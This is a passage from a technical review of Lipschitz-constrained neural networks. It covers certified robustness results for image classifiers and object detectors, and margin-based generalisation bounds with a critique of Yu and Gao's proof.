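The constraint lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 16 points, but it made accuracy more stable under long attacks. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network scored 91.7% against 100 attack steps and then steadily lost accuracy as the attack continued, while the nonexpansive network stopped losing accuracy after 10,000 steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Madry and colleagues, who had trained their networks against attacks that limit the change to each pixel rather than the Euclidean length of the whole change.

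### Limiting the network as a whole

All these designs bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds, which doubles the overall bound for |x|. An alternative is to keep ordinary ReLU layers and constrain a tighter bound. LipSDP, the optimisation method described in the previous section, gives exactly 1 for the two-unit network that computes |x|, so a network that only has to satisfy LipSDP's condition can compute |x| this way.

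Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, build networks that automatically satisfy the LipSDP condition, which is that a large matrix assembled from all the weights has no negative eigenvalues. They factorise this matrix into a triangular matrix, a block-diagonal matrix and the transpose of the triangular matrix. The requirement then reduces to one condition on each diagonal block, and formulas turn freely trained parameters into weights that meet every condition. The method covers residual blocks with several layers inside them, where earlier constructions allowed only one. On 121 small tabular data sets, they report accuracy 3% to 13% higher than with SLL layers, a leading residual design that constrains each layer separately. These gains may not extend to images, where the matrices are far larger.

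### What the best certified networks achieve

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as two leading approaches to certifying robustness to perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the majority vote. Each prediction therefore takes many passes through the network, and the guarantees hold only with high probability. A Lipschitz network needs one pass, and its guarantee is certain if the computed bound is correct.

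*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the strongest results for Lipschitz networks. Its optimiser keeps each weight matrix orthogonal by multiplying it at every step by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough, and one exact correction per pass through the data removes the accumulated error. Instead of using convolutions, the network shifts some channels by one pixel horizontally or vertically, which only rearranges values. Its activation function takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels.

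The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. A perturbation of the smallest radius can change all 3,072 input values by about two thirds of a grey level each. The Cayley network has orthogonal layers and AOL has nearly orthogonal ones. Both are earlier designs than BRONet, an orthogonal network from 2025.

| Network | Clean | Certified, 0.14 | Certified, 0.28 | Certified, 0.42 |
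|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL, 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet layers, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL shows the trade-off most clearly. Among the models trained without generated images, it has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, but its clean accuracy is the lowest in the table. Adding training images generated by a diffusion model helped more than any change of architecture between BRONet and LipNeXt.

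Adversarial training still gives much higher robust accuracy, though without proof. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues reported 84.86% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, which is 29 points above LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a smaller radius. Part of the gap may be robustness that LipNeXt has but its certificate does not cover.

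The loss of accuracy is greater on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. A LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters classified 57.0% of clean images correctly and had certificates for 41.2% at radius 0.14. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated training images, had certificates for 40.7%, so the much larger model gained little at this radius. At radius 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an older network called LiResNet. Spread over a 224×224 colour image, a radius of 1 is again only about two thirds of a grey level per value.

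A certificate is also reliable only if the program that computes it is correct. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the standard code for one family of certified networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58 for a model that attacks could easily fool within that radius. Brau and colleagues also raise the concern that LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic could undermine its bound, which assumes exact orthogonality.

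### An object detector

The loss of accuracy and expressive power under a norm constraint may vary more than image classification suggests. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt an object detector, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), with orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort. It constrained the part that names objects but not the part that positions the boxes, so the detector has no certificates. A second version, SLipSSD, loosens the constraint by multiplying each convolution's output by a factor that depends on the layer's shape.

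Lébé and colleagues scored the detectors by mean average precision, counting a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one enough. They used up to six attacks, including ones that make a detector miss objects, detect objects that aren't there or mislabel them. The last column of the table gives the worst and best scores across the attacks.

| Data and attack radius | Detector | Clean | Under attack |
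|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, everyday objects, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 0.0–2.6 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.0–40.0 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6–52.0 |
| KITTI, road scenes, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 20.9–34.8 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8–76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3–76.4 |
| LARD, airport runways, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 1.6–16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 15.4–34.8 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3–47.7 |

On Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, the stricter constraint lowered clean precision by 22 points. On KITTI and LARD, which have three classes and one class respectively, it lowered precision by 3 points or less, and SLipSSD was slightly better than the standard SSD. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on Pascal VOC. The standard SSD may also have had an advantage there if it started from pretrained weights, which an orthogonal backbone cannot use.

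They also combined SLipSSD with adversarial training and tested it on Pascal VOC at radius 5. It scored 2.9 points lower than an adversarially trained SSD on clean images. It did slightly worse against the two kinds of attack used in training (13.2 versus 16.8, and 31.9 versus 33.3) but better against the other four, by 1.6 to 15.3 points. The constrained detector took about twice as long to train but takes no longer to run than the original.

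### Smoothness takes parameters

Model size sets another price. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that a small model cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose that N training inputs have d dimensions and a typical length of 1, that their labels contain some noise, and that a model with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow. Then, apart from constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

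$$\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}}.$$

The reasoning is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant K takes almost the same value at nearly every random input, and the chance that it differs from that value by a fixed amount is about $e^{-d/K^2}$. The chance that one fixed function matches the noise at all N inputs is then about $e^{-Nd/K^2}$. A model with p adjustable parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about $Nd/K^2$.

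About N parameters can be enough to fit N labels, but the Lipschitz constant must then be at least about √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Reducing it to about 1 takes d times as many parameters, or 154 million for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Shrinking the scores doesn't avoid this requirement, because the theorem concerns matching target values of a fixed size. The parameter count is only a rough guide, because the theorem leaves the constants unspecified and assumes that the inputs spread out in all d dimensions, while real photographs vary in far fewer directions.

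LipNeXt's results fit the law loosely. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But the law gives only a necessary condition, and extra parameters can also lower certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small data set.

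## What do margin-based Rademacher bounds say about the generalisation gap?

A margin-based bound guarantees a small generalisation gap for a network that has small weights and classifies most of its training data with a wide margin. For a row-limited network of the size Yu and Gao trained on MNIST, the bound guarantees nothing until the margin reaches about 5, and guaranteeing a gap below ten percentage points requires a margin of about 49. Yu and Gao's formula gives different figures because their proof loses a factor of 2 at each hidden layer and overestimates the contribution of the biases. The best-known spectral-norm bounds are no better for networks of this size.

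### Fitting random signs

Attach to each of the N training inputs a random sign $\lambda_i$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions $F$ is

$$R(F) = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\left[\,\sup_{f \in F}\; \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i f(x_i)\right].$$

For each pattern of signs, we pick the function in the class that matches it best, then average the scores over all patterns. The signs are random, so a class that matches them well can also fit noise in real labels.

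With four inputs, a constant function with values between −1 and 1 can at best match the majority of the signs. All four signs agree in 2 of the 16 patterns, which gives a score of 1. They split three to one in 8 patterns, for a score of ½, and evenly in the other 6, for a score of 0. The average is 0.375. With N inputs, the complexity of the class of constants is at most 1/√N, because many random signs nearly cancel out. With 60,000 inputs it is about 0.003. The class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 scores 1 on every pattern, however many inputs there are.

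### From complexity to test error

Suppose there are two classes and the network has one output, with the other class's score fixed at zero. The margin is then $f(x)$ for inputs of one class and $-f(x)$ for inputs of the other. In this setting, the bound from which Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start their analysis becomes

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{share of training points with margin below } \gamma \;+\; \frac{2R(F)}{\gamma} \;+\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

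with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data.

The proof replaces the count of errors with a "ramp" loss, which is 1 for margins below zero, 0 for margins above γ, and a straight line in between. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error count. Its slope has magnitude 1/γ, so applying it to every function in the class multiplies the complexity by at most 1/γ. The last term in the bound allows for an unlucky sample, and is 0.02 for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01.

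Raising the margin threshold γ shrinks the complexity term but leaves more training points below it. If nearly all training points have margins above γ, the other two terms bound the generalisation gap. This version of the bound requires choosing γ before training, but Bartlett and colleagues' final theorem holds for every γ at once.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

We still need to bound R for networks whose weight matrices have rows of length at most c. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro do this in the 2015 paper that introduced the path norm, by removing one layer at a time, starting from the output. We leave out the biases for now and define $v = \sum_i \lambda_i h(x_i)$, where $h(x)$ is the vector of values in the last hidden layer.

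1. The signed sum of the network's outputs is the inner product of the output row with $v$. The best output row of length c points along $v$ and gives $c\|v\|_2$.
2. The vector $v$ has n entries, one for each unit in the last hidden layer. The constraint limits each row separately, so all n units can use whichever row is best for a single unit. The length of $v$ can therefore reach √n times its largest possible entry.
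3. Each entry is the signed sum for a network with one layer fewer, followed by a ReLU. A standard result, the contraction lemma, allows us to drop the ReLU at the cost of a factor of 2.

Together these give $R_L \le 2c\sqrt n\,R_{L-1}$, where $R_L$ is the complexity with L weight layers. After L − 1 rounds only a linear function with weights of length c remains, and its complexity is at most $c\sqrt{2/N}\,\max_i\|x_i\|_2$. The result is

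$$R_L \;\le\; c^L\,(2\sqrt n)^{L-1}\sqrt{\frac2N}\;\max_i\|x_i\|_2.$$

The factor of 2 comes from absolute values. The length of $v$ depends on the absolute value of each entry, so a hidden unit can match the signs or their opposites, whichever works better. The ramp loss adds no such factor because R is defined without absolute values.

Yu and Gao extend the argument to networks with biases of size at most b. Their Theorem 5.1 is

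$$R_L \;\le\; c^L\, n^{(L-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac2N}\;\max_i\|x_i\|_2 \;+\; b\,\frac{(c\sqrt n)^L-1}{c\sqrt n-1}.$$

### Two steps in Yu and Gao's proof

In the preprint's proof, Yu and Gao include the factor of 2 when they apply the contraction lemma, but leave it out of the recursion that follows. They also quote the 2015 theorem without its factor of $2^{L-1}$. For three weight layers, the missing factor is 4.

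A layer-by-layer proof can't simply leave out the factor of two. Neyshabur and his co-authors give an example with three data points in which taking weighted combinations of functions and applying a ReLU raises the complexity by a twelfth. The proof of Theorem 5.1 as written therefore doesn't establish the theorem. The example doesn't show that the theorem is false, because the increase is far less than a doubling and the example limits the sum of absolute weights in a row rather than the row's Euclidean norm.

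There is a good repair. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, peel off layers inside an exponential function and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then collect inside the logarithm, where $2^L$ becomes $L \ln 2$, and a well-chosen scale for the exponential reduces this to a multiple of √L. Their theorem limits the Frobenius norm of each matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A hidden matrix with n rows of length at most c has a Frobenius norm of at most c√n, and the output row has one of at most c. Without biases, their theorem therefore gives

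$$R_L \;\le\; \left(\sqrt{2L\ln 2}+1\right) c^L\, n^{(L-1)/2}\,\frac{\bar x}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\bar x$ is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. For three layers the leading factor is 3.04, which is a modest gain on the 4 from ordinary peeling. For ten layers it is 4.7 instead of 512.

In this derivation, the row limit affects the bound only by limiting the Frobenius norms. Measuring those norms directly in the trained network and using them in the theorem gives a bound that is at least as tight.

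The other step handles the biases. At each layer, Yu and Gao need the complexity of the constant functions between −b and b, and they bound it by b. This bound is valid but loose, because the complexity is at most b/√N, as in the example with four inputs. Their bias term therefore doesn't shrink as the training data grows. With c = 0.3, three layers and width 784, it equals 80b. For 60,000 images, using b/√N at each layer makes the term 245 times smaller.

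Yu and Gao's training rule doesn't limit the biases, so b has to come from the trained network. The usual way to allow this, described by Golowich and colleagues, is to prove the bound for a series of limits, each double the last, and then use the smallest limit that the network meets. This makes the bound slightly looser.

### The bound for MNIST

For c = 0.3, L = 3 and n = 784, the factor $c^L n^{(L-1)/2}$ is 21.2. The root-mean-square length of an MNIST image is about 9.4, and √60,000 is 245. Every row of the table uses the root-mean-square length instead of the maximum length, which the proofs allow. The corrected rows also omit the √2, which is unnecessary for Euclidean lengths.

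| Version of the bound | Complexity R | Margin for 2R/γ = 1 | Margin for 2R/γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.1, no biases | 1.15 | 2.3 | 23 |
| Factor of 2 restored, no biases | 3.24 | 6.5 | 65 |
| Frobenius version, no biases | 2.46 | 4.9 | 49 |
| Theorem 5.1, biases up to 0.1 | 9.14 | 18 | 183 |
| Both steps corrected, biases up to 0.1 | 3.36 | 6.7 | 67 |

The two errors have opposite effects. Theorem 5.1 is too optimistic without biases, but even small biases make it far too pessimistic. With b = 0.1, R would still be 8.0 even with infinite data.

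A margin of 4.9 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%, which is realistic for an easy task such as telling zeros from ones. But at that margin the bound only just falls below 100% error. At a margin of 49, the logarithmic loss is below $10^{-21}$, so training would have practically no loss left to reduce well before getting that far. Classifying all ten digits would be harder still. Bartlett and colleagues note that treating each class's score separately usually introduces a factor of √k for k classes, which would raise the threshold of 4.9 to about 16.

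Better constants could not bring the last column below about 5. If all the rows in each hidden layer are parallel, the network can compute $21.2\,\max(0, u \cdot x)$, or its negative, for any unit vector $u$. If $u$ weights every pixel equally, $u \cdot x$ averages 3.66 over MNIST images, and these two functions alone have a Rademacher complexity of about 0.25. The whole class contains both functions, so no proof can get its R below that.

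Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro prove a more general version of this limitation. If we replace one unit with n copies of itself and average them, the function stays the same. The averaging row has n weights of 1/n, so its Euclidean norm is 1/√n, and the product of the row norms falls by a factor of √n. With enough units, networks of three or more layers can fit any labelling of a set of points while keeping their row norms as small as we like. A row-norm limit therefore can't ensure generalisation unless something also limits the width.

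Limiting the sum of the absolute weights in each row to M avoids the problem, because the absolute weights in the averaging row sum to 1 for any n. Under this constraint, Golowich and colleagues obtain a bound proportional to $M^L\sqrt{L + 1 + \ln n_0}$, where $n_0$ is the number of inputs. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on the width of the hidden layers. The approximation theorem for GroupSort networks imposes the same limit on every layer after the first.

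### Bounds that use the spectral norm

Bartlett and colleagues replace peeling with a covering argument. They approximate each weight matrix by one from a finite list, and any error made at one layer grows by at most the spectral norm of each layer above it. Counting the combinations on the lists gives a complexity term of

$$\frac{\bar x}{\gamma\sqrt N}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_2\;\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{s_l}{\|W_l\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

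apart from constants and logarithms, where $s_l$ is the sum of the row lengths of $W_l$. Here the product runs only over spectral norms, and the correction for each layer is added rather than multiplied. The argument also needs no extra factor for the number of classes.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach a similar bound with a simpler proof. Add random noise to every weight, and make it as large as possible while no score moves by γ/4 or more at least half the time. A network that tolerates a lot of noise needs only roughly specified weights, so it has had less opportunity to memorise its training data. PAC-Bayes theory turns this into a bound in which the cost is the sum of the squared weights divided by twice the variance of the noise. The tolerable noise depends on the spectral norms,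 because the change in output is at most

$$e\,\|x\|_2\,\prod_l\|W_l\|_2\;\sum_l\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2},$$

where $U_l$ is the noise added to layer $l$ and each $\|U_l\|_2$ is at most $\|W_l\|_2/L$. The resulting complexity term, again without constants and logarithms, is

$$\frac{\max_i\|x_i\|_2}{\gamma\sqrt N}\;\prod_l\|W_l\|_2\;\sqrt{L^2 n\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}}.$$

Bartlett and colleagues show that the PAC-Bayes bound is never tighter than their own, since the sum of n row lengths is at most √n times the Frobenius norm, with equality when every row has the same length. Farnia and colleagues nevertheless extend the PAC-Bayes proof to other activation functions and then to networks under attack.

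### Width and depth

The table compares how the complexity grows with width and depth when every row has length exactly c. It omits the data-dependent factor, constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Hidden rows parallel | Hidden rows perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| Row norms, ordinary peeling | $2^{L-1}c^L n^{(L-1)/2}$ | $2^{L-1}c^L n^{(L-1)/2}$ |
| Frobenius norms | $\sqrt L\,c^L n^{(L-1)/2}$ | $\sqrt L\,c^L n^{(L-1)/2}$ |
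| Spectral norms, covering or PAC-Bayes | $L^{3/2}c^L n^{L/2}$ | $L^{3/2}c^L n$ |

Row and Frobenius norms don't depend on the directions of the rows, so the bounds that use them are the same in both columns. The spectral bounds do depend on direction, and in deep networks with perpendicular rows they are much smaller than the others, by a factor of several thousand at six layers and width 784. But at three layers, the depth of Yu and Gao's networks, all the bounds in the right-hand column are proportional to n, and the spectral bounds depend more strongly on depth. If the rows are parallel, the spectral bounds are larger than the others at every depth.

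A strict spectral limit doesn't make these bounds useful either, because they can still exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. In a three-layer network of width 784 with orthogonal hidden matrices and every spectral norm equal to 1, the output is at most about as large as the input, apart from the effect of the biases. Even if every margin reached that maximum, the covering bound would be 9.1, again without constants and logarithms, and bringing it down to 1 would take about 5 million training images. The complexity term in the PAC-Bayes bound is nearly 4,900 with the explicit constants from its proof.

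For comparison, the older parameter-counting approach gives roughly $Ln/\sqrt N$, or 9.6. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro point out that, even with the most favourable margins, their bound is tighter only if each matrix's Frobenius norm is much smaller than $\sqrt{n/L}$ times its spectral norm. That requires a few large singular values and many small ones. An orthogonal matrix has equal singular values, so orthogonal layers, which work best for certified robustness, are the least favourable case for these bounds.

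Golowich and colleagues prove that limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices can't by itself remove the dependence on width. For some data and some 1-Lipschitz loss, the complexity of the class is at least proportional to $\beta^L\sqrt{n/N}$. For networks with more than one layer, their proof uses an activation function that doesn't act on each entry separately, so it doesn't establish this lower bound for ReLU.

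Constraining different norms in different layers can remove the bound's dependence on width, but the number of examples needed can be very large. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that depends only on the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others. The result builds on a simpler class with Frobenius norm at most B, for which learning to accuracy ε takes about $2^{B^2/\varepsilon^2}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For B = 2, this formula gives about 65,000 examples for an accuracy of 0.5 and $2^{400}$ for an accuracy of 0.1.

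A bound's dependence on depth is easier to reduce, at least in principle. A chain of single ReLU units connected by positive weights computes the same functions as one unit, so a bound that grows with the length of the chain is looser than necessary. Golowich and colleagues extend this observation to wider networks. If a very deep network's product of Frobenius norms is not much larger than its product of spectral norms, at least one layer must be close to rank one, so it passes on little more than a single number. Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix barely changes the network's output. The network then behaves like a shallower one followed by a function of one variable, which adds little complexity.

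The resulting bound has no explicit dependence on depth, but it shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$ instead of $N^{-1/2}$. For 60,000 examples, it is tighter than the √L version only beyond about 245 layers, and the logarithmic factors raise that threshold further. It also assumes that the product of the Frobenius norms stays bounded, which Golowich and colleagues call quite restrictive in practice. Under a row limit of 0.3 at width 784, each hidden layer can multiply that product by 8.4, so removing a factor of √L would make little difference.

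### Why margins must be divided by norms

These bounds all depend on the ratio of a norm to the margin, so a margin is only informative relative to the size of the weights. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a bound without the norms, such as $L\sqrt n/(\gamma\sqrt N)$. Multiplying the output weights and biases by a large constant raises every margin without changing a prediction, so it could push this bound almost to zero for any network that fits its training data. The formula would then wrongly imply that a network trained on random labels performs well on new data. Dividing the margins by the norms prevents this, because both grow by the same factor.

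The same correction applies when we compare networks trained under different row limits. Suppose a three-layer network has a margin of 1 under c = 0.2, and another of the same width has a margin of 10 under c = 0.5. Dividing each margin by $c^3$ gives 125 and 80, so the network with the smaller raw margin has the better bound. For a network with a single output and no biases, the path norm is a better divisor than $c^L$, because rescaling the hidden units doesn't change it.

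Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the point with AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random ones. The two networks have similar distributions of raw margins, although only the one trained on true labels generalises to new images. Dividing the margins by the spectral complexity (the product and correction factor in the covering bound) and by the size of the data makes those for random labels clearly smaller than those for true labels. The normalised margins for MNIST are far larger than those for CIFAR-10, as expected for an easier task. The normalised margins for CIFAR-100 are about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

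The normalisation also corrects for weight growth during training. The product of the spectral norms keeps rising after the gap between training and test error has levelled off, because the optimiser keeps enlarging the weights to increase the margins. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes training as a search for a good trade-off between the norms and the margins. But the choice of norm still matters. Of two networks, one may have the larger margin relative to its spectral norms but the smaller margin relative to its row norms, and the theorems alone don't determine which comparison better predicts the gap.

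### Sharper bounds since 2025

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, meaning too large to guarantee anything, or impossible to evaluate because they contain unknown constants. Recent papers try to tighten several parts of these bounds.

One approach uses all the singular values instead of only the largest. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) measures each matrix with a Schatten quasi-norm, which raises the singular values to a small power and adds them up. As the power approaches zero, the sum approaches the rank, so a matrix with a few large singular values and many negligible ones counts as simple. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) applies a related idea to transformers and chooses the best spectral measure after training.

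*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the older spectral bounds can be derived from a tighter bound by replacing terms of the form log(1 + x) with x. For x = 1,000, that replaces 6.9 with 1,000. Keeping the logarithms can make the bound exponentially smaller. In one family of examples indexed by t, the new bound shrinks roughly as $e^{-2t}$ and the spectral one as $e^{-t}$. This compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't show how close either is to the actual gap.

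*Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) also uses the peeling argument for row norms. It considers networks with biases and rows of length at most 1, in a setting where examples arrive one at a time. The proof takes the same step from a whole layer to its best single row, which introduces a factor of √n per layer.

Other authors measure how far the weights have moved from their random initialisation, since training may change a wide network only slightly. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) bounds the complexity of deep ReLU networks near their initialisation without an explicit dependence on depth, whereas earlier bounds of this kind usually grew exponentially with depth. It leaves open whether a similar bound holds for much narrower networks.

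The most encouraging result for ordinary networks comes from *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), which combines the distance from initialisation with a path norm. Its bound grows only logarithmically with width, where earlier bounds of this type often grew as √n. A lower bound on the Rademacher complexity matches it up to a constant factor. In experiments the bounds stayed below 1 even for networks with far more parameters than training examples. The bounds cover only networks with one hidden layer, so they don't apply to the networks with two hidden layers in Yu and Gao's main experiments.

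## Do smaller norms go with smaller generalisation gaps in practice?

Limiting a network's norms often raises its accuracy on new, unperturbed data, usually by less than five percentage points, but this doesn't always mean less overfitting. In the fully connected networks where the gap shrank most, it shrank mainly because the constrained networks fitted their training data less well. Among networks trained with different settings and no norm limit, small norms are a poor predictor of small gaps, and networks with smaller spectral norms tend to have larger gaps.

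### Yu and Gao's CIFAR-10 test

Yu and Gao trained ten fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, each with hidden layers of 2,048 and 1,024 units. They compared their row limit with weight decay (an L2 penalty) and an L1 penalty, which sums absolute weights instead of squared ones.

| Regularisation | Strengths tried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.21% |
| Row limit c | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 73.36%, 74.52%, 73.49% |
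| L2 penalty | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 | 61.51%, 74.56%, 72.17% |
| L1 penalty | 0.0001, 0.00001, 0.000001 | 52.95%, 67.16%, 73.68% |

The best row limit raised accuracy by 2.3 points over no regularisation. The best L2 penalty (ordinary weight decay) raised it by a further 0.04 points, or four images out of 10,000. An accuracy measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so this difference is too small to rank the two methods. The row limit looks less sensitive to its setting, c, but Yu and Gao varied c by a factor of only 1.5 and the L2 penalty by a factor of 100.

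They conclude that the row limit reduces overfitting. But they give no training accuracies, so the generalisation gap could have shrunk by much more than 2.3 points or not at all. They also report a single accuracy for each setting, with no estimate of how much it varies between training runs.

The baseline is also puzzlingly high, at 21 points above the 51% that Farnia and colleagues got from an unregularised network with two hidden layers of 512 units. Extra width seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Training on shifted or mirrored copies of the images might explain it, and would itself have reduced overfitting, but Yu and Gao don't mention doing this.

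On MNIST, the baseline looks weak. Yu and Gao's network scored 96.88% on clean digits without regularisation and 97.91% with c = 0.4, but Srivastava and colleagues put the best plain networks, without dropout or pretraining, at about 98.4%. A better-trained baseline might have matched the regularised network.

### Two ways to close a gap

A gap can close because test accuracy rises or because training accuracy falls, but only the first makes the classifier more useful. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has almost no gap, because it scores about 10% on both training and test data.

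Farnia and colleagues report both accuracies, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives percentages for their CIFAR-10 networks under standard training, before and after spectral normalisation. The fully connected networks use ELU, a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 → 100 | 79 → 79 | 21 → 21 |
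| Inception | 100 → 100 | 85 → 86 | 15 → 14 |
| ResNet | 100 → 100 | 80 → 83 | 20 → 17 |
| One hidden layer | 98 → 68 | 49 → 53 | 49 → 15 |
| Two hidden layers | 99 → 79 | 51 → 56 | 48 → 23 |

In the ResNet, the gap narrowed by 3 points, entirely because test accuracy improved. In the network with one hidden layer, it narrowed by 34 points, and 30 of those came from worse training accuracy. Test accuracy still rose by 4 points, so the lost training accuracy did no harm here, but anyone who looked only at the gap would greatly overestimate the benefit.

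Farnia and colleagues ran five more comparisons with standard training: an AlexNet with ELU on CIFAR-10, three networks on MNIST, and an AlexNet on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Test accuracy stayed the same to the nearest percentage point in all five. In three, the network without normalisation had the best validation accuracy.

None of the ten comparisons shows a loss of accuracy, but the design makes losses unlikely because Farnia and colleagues chose the limit β by validation accuracy, with no limit as one of the options. They used only 500 validation images, which gives a standard error of nearly 2 points at 80% accuracy, so the choice of β was noisy.

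Farnia and colleagues found that spectral normalisation tightened AlexNet's margin-based bound about a hundredfold under standard training but left its training and test accuracy, and so its generalisation gap, unchanged. This result fits the theory poorly, but it can happen when a bound starts far above 100% error.

### Penalising the spectral norm

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, tested a spectral norm penalty on four combinations of convolutional network and image set, each with batch sizes of 64 and 4,096. In all eight comparisons, test accuracy was higher with the penalty than with no regularisation, by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points. With large batches, the penalty also gave higher accuracy than weight decay for all four combinations, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With small batches, it gave higher accuracy than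 weight decay for two combinations and lower accuracy for the other two.

Yoshida and Miyato define the generalisation gap as the smallest difference between training and test accuracy at any moment when test accuracy exceeds a chosen threshold. On this definition, the spectral penalty had the smallest gap in five of the eight comparisons. They write that it had the smallest gap everywhere except on one image set, STL-10, but in their table weight decay also did better than the spectral penalty for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 with small batches, with a gap of 8.0 points against 9.5.

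The definition also compares networks at different stages of training. For that DenseNet, the threshold was a test accuracy of 67%. The unregularised network peaked at 67.5%, and by the time it passed the threshold it had fitted about 99% of the training data, so its gap was 31.7 points. The penalised network passed the threshold much earlier, and its gap of 9.5 points was measured when its training accuracy was between 76% and 81%. But Yoshida and Miyato report that training accuracy eventually exceeded 95% with every method. Since the penalised network's test accuracy was 70.9%, its gap at the end must have been at least 24 points, so most of the apparent 22-point advantage had probably disappeared.

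As evidence for the mechanism, they also report that during training the gradient of the loss with respect to test inputs grew along with the gap, while the gradient with respect to training inputs shrank. They conclude that sensitivity to the input matters for generalisation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the loss has almost no gradient where a network is confidently right and a large one where it is confidently wrong. A network that makes more test errors will therefore have larger loss gradients on test inputs even if its function is no steeper.

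### Limiting each layer

In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) imposed a hard limit on weight-matrix norms, using the rule that Farnia and colleagues later adopted. They tried it with the spectral norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and the largest in any column, but not with the L2,∞ norm.

Gouk and colleagues illustrated the intended effect of such a limit by training networks on 1,000 points from the curve sin(x) + cos(19x)/5, a slow wave with a ripple on top. The ripple is a fifth as high as the wave, but its slope reaches 3.8, compared with 1 for the wave. At intermediate limits, the networks fitted the wave but not the ripple. With a limit of 1 per layer, they failed to fit even the wave, although its slope never exceeds 1. Gouk and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser. For the spectral norm,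 limited capacity probably contributed too, because a shallow ReLU network under that limit can't represent even |x|.

The CIFAR image networks are VGG19, a plain deep convolutional network, and the SVHN network is a smaller, related one. The spectral limit had the following effect on their test accuracy.

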